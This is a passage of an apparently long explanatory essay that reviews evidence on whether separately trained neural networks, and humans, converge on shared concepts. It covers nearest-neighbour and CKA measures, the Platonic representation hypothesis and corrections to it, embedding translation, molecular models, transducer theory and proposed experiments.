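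Wentworth does not think that natural concepts are compulsory. A system could in principle simulate everything at the quantum level, or learn from exponentially more data, but using natural concepts takes far less computation and data. This seems right for planets, which nobody could track atom by atom. However, no theorem here shows that efficient and accurate reasoning must use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an intuitive argument. A natural latent, where one exists, is both the smallest summary that mediates between a system's observations and the largest summary that all of them reveal. A system with limited bandwidth will tend to keep the smallest such summary, and one that can't rely on any single observation will tend to keep the largest.

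The concepts a system uses also depend on its goals. The published review of the post about the bar adds that agents will draw finer distinctions among the features that matter to their decisions, which the formalism can't represent. Harwood suggests proving that any agent that succeeds at its goals must use a certain set of concepts, or that no agent can pursue goals stated in other terms better than chance. The pixel game shows that such a theorem couldn't cover every environment. Wentworth treats the question as empirical for the physical world, and says that the hypothesis would be false if capable, general-purpose systems with different goals failed to converge on the same concepts.

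## Measured agreement between AI systems and with humans

To partly test whether different minds learn the same concepts, researchers can train neural networks separately and compare the results. A network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The first number in one network's list has nothing to do with the first number in another's, so researchers compare how each network arranges many inputs relative to one another, rather than comparing the lists directly.

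### How to compare two learners

One common measure counts shared neighbours. Suppose we give 1,024 pictures to a vision network and their captions to a language network. For each picture, we find the ten other pictures with the closest embeddings, and for its caption, the ten closest other captions. If three of those captions belong to three of those pictures, the item scores 0.3. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average over all items. Two networks that arrange the items in the same way score 1, and two unrelated networks score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

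This measure ignores exact distances and everything beyond the tenth neighbour. It can also exaggerate agreement in a small collection. If only two of the pictures show cars, both networks may treat them as neighbours, even if one network groups cars by model and the other by viewing angle.

Another method is to fit a linear map from one network's embeddings to the other's. Researchers fit the map on some inputs and test it on others, because an unrestricted linear map can fit almost any two networks if there are fewer examples than dimensions. Allowing only rotations makes the test stricter, since a rotation leaves all distances unchanged. But two networks can use different concepts even when a linear map fits perfectly. In the spinning gear example, a linear map can translate exactly between a network that stores temperature and rotation speed and one that stores their sum and difference.

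Translating between two networks' embeddings is harder without matching pairs, using only the overall shape of each network's collection. Success is strong evidence that the networks share a common geometry. But if the shape is symmetrical, a translation can swap the two sides and still fit, so researchers need some matching pairs withheld from the translation method to check the result.

Comparisons with people often use odd-one-out judgments. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes a task in which people see photographs of three objects and pick the one least like the other two. The third object supplies a context, so tomato and milk go together if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine. To score a network, *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) pairs the two objects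 with the most similar embeddings and counts how often a person picked the remaining one. Random guessing would match the person's choice a third of the time. The network and the person may make the same choice for different reasons. Given a strawberry, a banana and a fire engine, a person might exclude the fire engine because nobody can eat it, and a network because it is made of metal.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

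*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the paper's analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the events that produced them are the objects.

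As part of their evidence, they compared 78 vision networks on photographs of places. Networks that did well on a broad set of visual tasks arranged the photographs in similar ways, while weak networks varied more. They also compared language networks with vision networks, using captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language network was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision networks' arrangement of the images.

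The scores were low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) followed the same procedure and reported a score of 0.135 for the language model OpenLLaMA-3B and the vision model DINOv2, meaning the two models had between one and two neighbours in ten in common. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) reported only 0.154 for a much larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B. The case for convergence therefore rested mainly on the upward trend in the scores.

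### Correcting for network size and chance

Large networks can score higher on similarity measures without agreeing any better. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons. One is width, the number of entries in an embedding. Measures that combine all the pairwise similarities, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), give a positive score even to unrelated networks, and this score grows with the ratio of width to the number of inputs. This ratio reached 8 in the comparison of language and vision networks.

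The other reason is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 10 layers each give 100 chances of a high score, and two with 80 layers each give 6,400.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. They then repeated the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. The score that about 5 per cent of the shuffles exceed becomes the new zero:

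corrected score = (raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the raw score is below the threshold. For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision networks. The correlation between a language network's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall geometry.

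*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes that agreement is limited to nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour score and CKA differ both in how much of the collection they cover and in whether they depend on exact distances. Networks agree across the whole collection on which inputs are related, but agreement weakens as the test requires distances to match more closely. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ranks the tests by strength, where one test is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. The same two networks can pass a weak test and fail a strong one, so a claim that they "converge" means little unless it names the test.

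### Agreement on broad categories

The small size of the collection, 1,024 items, affected the scores more than the choice of measure did. Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours in larger collections, up to 15 million captioned images, and the score for OpenLLaMA and DINOv2 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still above chance, which would give less than 0.000001, but it means the two networks shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language networks kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure can still detect agreement at this size.

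Agreement hardly changed as the collection grew when the number of neighbours compared was kept at 1 per cent of the collection, which is 150,000 neighbours in a collection of 15 million. The networks place a car among other cars, but they mostly differ in which other car they place closest to it.

The upward trend also weakened. Among 55 language models, recent ones that scored higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge aligned with vision less well than the earlier trend predicted. The trend partly continued on HellaSwag, a common-sense test that measures something closer to text prediction.

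Short captions leave out much of what a picture shows, which might explain the disagreement. Koepke and colleagues tested this with computer-written captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions increased agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. With long captions, agreement between a language network and a vision network on how to rank all the distances between images was 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two vision networks. Within single categories, such as one breed of dog, the figure was 77 to 85 per cent. The higher figure within categories does not fit as well with the conclusion that the networks share only coarse structure.

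The result gives mixed support to the natural abstraction hypothesis. Learners seem to reach the concept "car" from either pictures or text. Finer distinctions, which are often needed to specify what people want, depend more on the type of input.

### Translating without matching pairs

Networks that all learn from text agree much more closely. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes vec2vec, a system that learns to translate between the embeddings of two text networks without examples of the same text embedded by both. It maps each embedding into a common space and from there into the other network's space. During training, a separate network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to make them harder to distinguish. The translator is also trained so that translating an embedding there and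 back returns roughly the original, and so that the similarities between texts stay about the same.

They trained each translator on a million short passages from each network, with no passage in common, and tested it on new passages. Across the 20 directions of translation between five text networks, the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated embedding was the right one 82 to 100 per cent of the time. Six of the 20 were easy, because leaving the embedding unchanged already found the right passage at least 99 per cent of the time. Those six were between three networks built on the same earlier model, BERT. The other 14 are better evidence of a common geometry.

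The translators did worse on unfamiliar text. Between the networks GTR and E5, accuracy fell from 84 per cent on passages like those used in training to 53 per cent on tweets and 1 per cent on medical records. The translated medical embeddings still pointed in nearly the right direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to the correct ones (1 would be a perfect match). But on average about 1,400 other records were closer than the correct one, so a translation can be roughly right and still lose what distinguishes a text from many others. Jha and colleagues also had to pick the best of several training runs, because some failed.

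### Models of molecules and materials

The evidence so far comes from text and photographs that people produced. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models, most of which learned from descriptions of matter instead. Some took molecules as input in the form of strings of letters, others used the positions of the atoms in space, and others handled proteins. A few were general language models.

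String-based and position-based models of small molecules agreed with each other better than language and vision networks do, according to a version of the nearest-neighbour measure. Models of protein sequences and models of protein shapes agreed nearly twice as well as the best such pairs for small molecules. Among models that predict a material's energy, the more accurate ones were more similar to UMA Medium, the most accurate. Most models also needed a similar number of dimensions, about 5 for small molecules and about 10 for a more varied set of materials, far fewer than the coordinates needed to place all the atoms.

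These results are more relevant to physics than agreement about captions, but they don't show that the models found the same structure independently. A string can specify which atoms a molecule contains and how they are bonded, and in this data set that nearly determines the atoms' positions. The two kinds of model therefore received much the same information in different forms. Most of the position-based models also learned from simulations rather than laboratory measurements. The simulations used density functional theory, which approximates the behaviour of electrons. Nearly all the materials models learned from data calculated with variants of one version of this theory, so they could have learned the same errors.

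The failures to converge support this concern. The model MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well but had little in common with the other accurate models. It had learned from a different data set and a different version of the theory. On familiar materials, models with different architectures but the same training data were more alike than models with the same architecture but different data. Shared training data may also explain part of the trend towards UMA Medium. UMA Medium learned from the data set used in the test, and other models that learned from it would both predict better and resemble UMA Medium more.

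Nearly all the materials models made poor predictions on large molecules unlike their training data, yet they represented almost the same information as each other. Architecture explained these similarities better than training data did. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this as a shared failure to represent what matters about the molecules. Agreement between learners therefore doesn't guarantee that they have found a good summary.

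### Comparisons with people

The THINGS database contains 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects. There are over a billion possible sets of three objects, so the judgments cover less than 0.5% of them. Researchers estimate the rest by fitting a model of perceived similarity between the objects to the judgments.

How well a language model matches people can depend on how researchers question it. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated the similarity between objects in three ways, using feature lists, odd-one-out choices and direct ratings of pairs. The table gives the percentage of the variation in human similarities that the model's similarities accounted for.

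| Task given to the language model | Human feature lists | Human odd-one-out choices | Human ratings of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists | 89 | 78 | 89 |
| Odd-one-out choices | 82 | 80 | 69 |
| Ratings of pairs | 32 | 14 | 51 |

The model's concepts appear close to human ones when measured with feature lists, but not when measured with ratings of pairs. People's answers were consistent across the three tasks, so the inconsistency came from the model.

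Agreement also varies with the kind of concept. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 4,442 words. Both models matched people well on matters such as emotion, but less well on what things feel like or how people move to use them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and its gains were associated with its additional training on images. We would expect this if learners share concepts only for the parts of the world that their data covers. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, so the gaps may have changed in size. Researchers testing newer models would still have to choose a task and a set of concepts.

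Researchers have also compared networks with brain recordings. Huh and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks represent images and language in ways that resemble the brain, and that training data plays a large part in this. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a test from the hypothesis. If the factors that make networks more alike also bring them closer to reality, and brains represent the same reality, those factors should also make networks more like brains. A positive result would not establish the cause, because human brains and language models both learn from human language.

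### Competing causes

Networks may agree because they learn from the same world, because people selected and described their data, because they have similar architectures, or because training favours simple functions. Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks to converge on a shared model of the world. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for only a few. Larger networks are more likely to be able to learn the best representation. When several representations fit the data, a bias toward simple functions narrows the options.

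Architecture matters when the inputs are of the same type. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models with random weights were more similar to one another than trained models were. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four language models and found that architecture family predicted agreement better than developer or data source did. Three of the four models grouped related words together, but only one reliably grouped true synonyms. This looks more like learning which words occur together than learning what they mean.

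Architecture doesn't explain the agreement between image and text networks. When Balestriero and LeCun compared a trained image network with an untrained text network, the agreement score was 0.010, exactly what chance would give, and it rose only with training.

The training objective also affects how closely networks agree. Balestriero and LeCun trained text networks of the same design on the same descriptions of 2.16 million web images, for the same number of steps. One learned to give similar embeddings to different descriptions of the same image, and scored 0.108 against DINOv2. Another learned to predict the next word and scored 0.071. A third learned to match damaged copies of a single description and scored 0.053. Two descriptions of the same beach can be worded differently, so the first network's objective favored discarding the wording and keeping the beach. This resembles the redundancy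 condition for natural latents, which keeps only information that can be recovered from each part on its own.

They also proved that separate networks will learn the same embedding, up to a rotation, if their training pairs connect the same states of the world and the best solution is unique up to rotation. The basic theorem assumes that each image or sentence fully determines the state of the world, which no real caption does.

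A network of this kind with only 109 million parameters, trained on descriptions of 940 million images, reached 0.184, higher than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-72B. However, another AI system had looked at the images and written two of the three descriptions for each, so the small network learned from text that already contained the results of machine vision. The comparison shows that a smaller network can reach higher agreement than a larger one, but it doesn't show that ordinary language contains enough information to reach the same score.

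None of these experiments isolates the preference for simple functions, because the trained networks all learned by similar methods and presumably share it.

### Minimal models of the same behaviour

A theoretical result in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, August 2026) shows where simplicity might come in. Cifuentes asks whether learners that predict the same behaviour must have similar internal models. He lists the same three reasons for convergence but doesn't test them against one another. A transducer is a machine with hidden states that receives actions and produces outputs with certain probabilities. For example, a machine might alternate between 0 and 1 when told to continue, and repeat its last output when told to stay. Two hidden states are enough for this. A machine with four can do the same, and merging its states in pairs gives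 the two-state machine.

Cifuentes proved that machines with nearly the same behaviour cannot always be reduced in this way to one common machine with only a small error. For one simple behaviour, the machines that produce it have no common reduced form, even if the allowed error is almost as large as possible. If such a reduction were always possible, learners trained on similar data would share a structure.

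The answer is better for linear transducers, whose states are vectors. Suppose a finite list of numbers can summarise everything in the past that helps to predict a given behaviour. Then the minimal linear machine for any behaviour within a small distance ε of the original can be mapped to the original's minimal machine with an error of at most 2Γε, where Γ is a constant that depends on the original behaviour. Minimal machines for exactly the same behaviour differ only by an invertible linear map, but such a map can mix separate concepts, such as temperature and rotation speed.

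He also proved a positive result for predictive transducers, whose states contain no information about the future beyond what past actions and outputs reveal. But the result requires the behaviours to be close after every history, however unlikely. Two behaviours that are almost indistinguishable overall can still have very different minimal machines if they diverge after one rare event.

The linear result covers only minimal machines, so it gives simplicity a role in learning. If training favours simple functions, networks may end up close to minimal, but Cifuentes offers no experiments showing this. The result also does not explain why the world has high-level structure. It assumes that a short enough summary of the past exists, and it applies equally whether a behaviour comes from physics or from human writing habits.

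### Similar geometry and shared concepts

Even if two networks arranged every input identically, they might not have the same concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. A network that responds the same way to horses and to cows seen at dusk might represent "horse" and sometimes make mistakes, or it might represent "horse or cow at dusk" and make none. Similarities between embeddings fit both readings. To decide which reading is right, we would need to know what the network uses the representation for.

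*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings of different kinds share a structure of meaning, but rejects the inference from this to a "Platonic" reality. Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint of convergence in terms of a probability distribution over events in the world. Such a distribution is not itself a representation, so it's unclear what it would mean for representations to converge on it.

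The measurements are encouraging about reading an AI system's concepts in human terms for broad categories and familiar text, but much less so for fine distinctions and unusual situations, where misreading a system's concept of "harm" or "consent" would probably do the most damage. A translated label is best treated as a guess. Researchers can test it by changing the part of the embedding that supposedly stands for the concept and checking whether the system's behaviour changes as one would expect from the human concept, including on inputs unlike those used to find the label.

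### An experiment to separate the causes

Most existing comparisons vary several possible causes at once. A cleaner experiment could place automatic recording stations at random locations, each with a thermal camera and a laser scanner. Nobody would choose, label or describe the recordings. One network would learn to predict the camera's later readings, and a network with a different architecture would do the same for the scanner. Researchers would then compare the two networks on millions of new moments that both instruments recorded, and correct for chance agreement.

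Any agreement between the networks in this experiment couldn't come from human descriptions and would be unlikely to come from a shared architecture. Researchers could then add one influence at a time, by giving both networks the same architecture or by training them only on moments that people found worth keeping. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) offers a way to vary the task too, by training two networks on the same data with different labels.

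Cellular automata can show what would happen in a world without high-level structure, which the stations can't. Researchers could train pairs of networks with different architectures to predict rows many steps ahead under rule 184 and under rule 30. Rule 184 has an exact summary, which counts the cars in each pair of cells, while rule 30 has no known exact summary. If the structure of the world drives agreement, the networks should agree much more under rule 184, and researchers should be able to read the number of cars from both networks. If the networks agreed just as much under rule 30, the agreement would have to come from the networks or their training.
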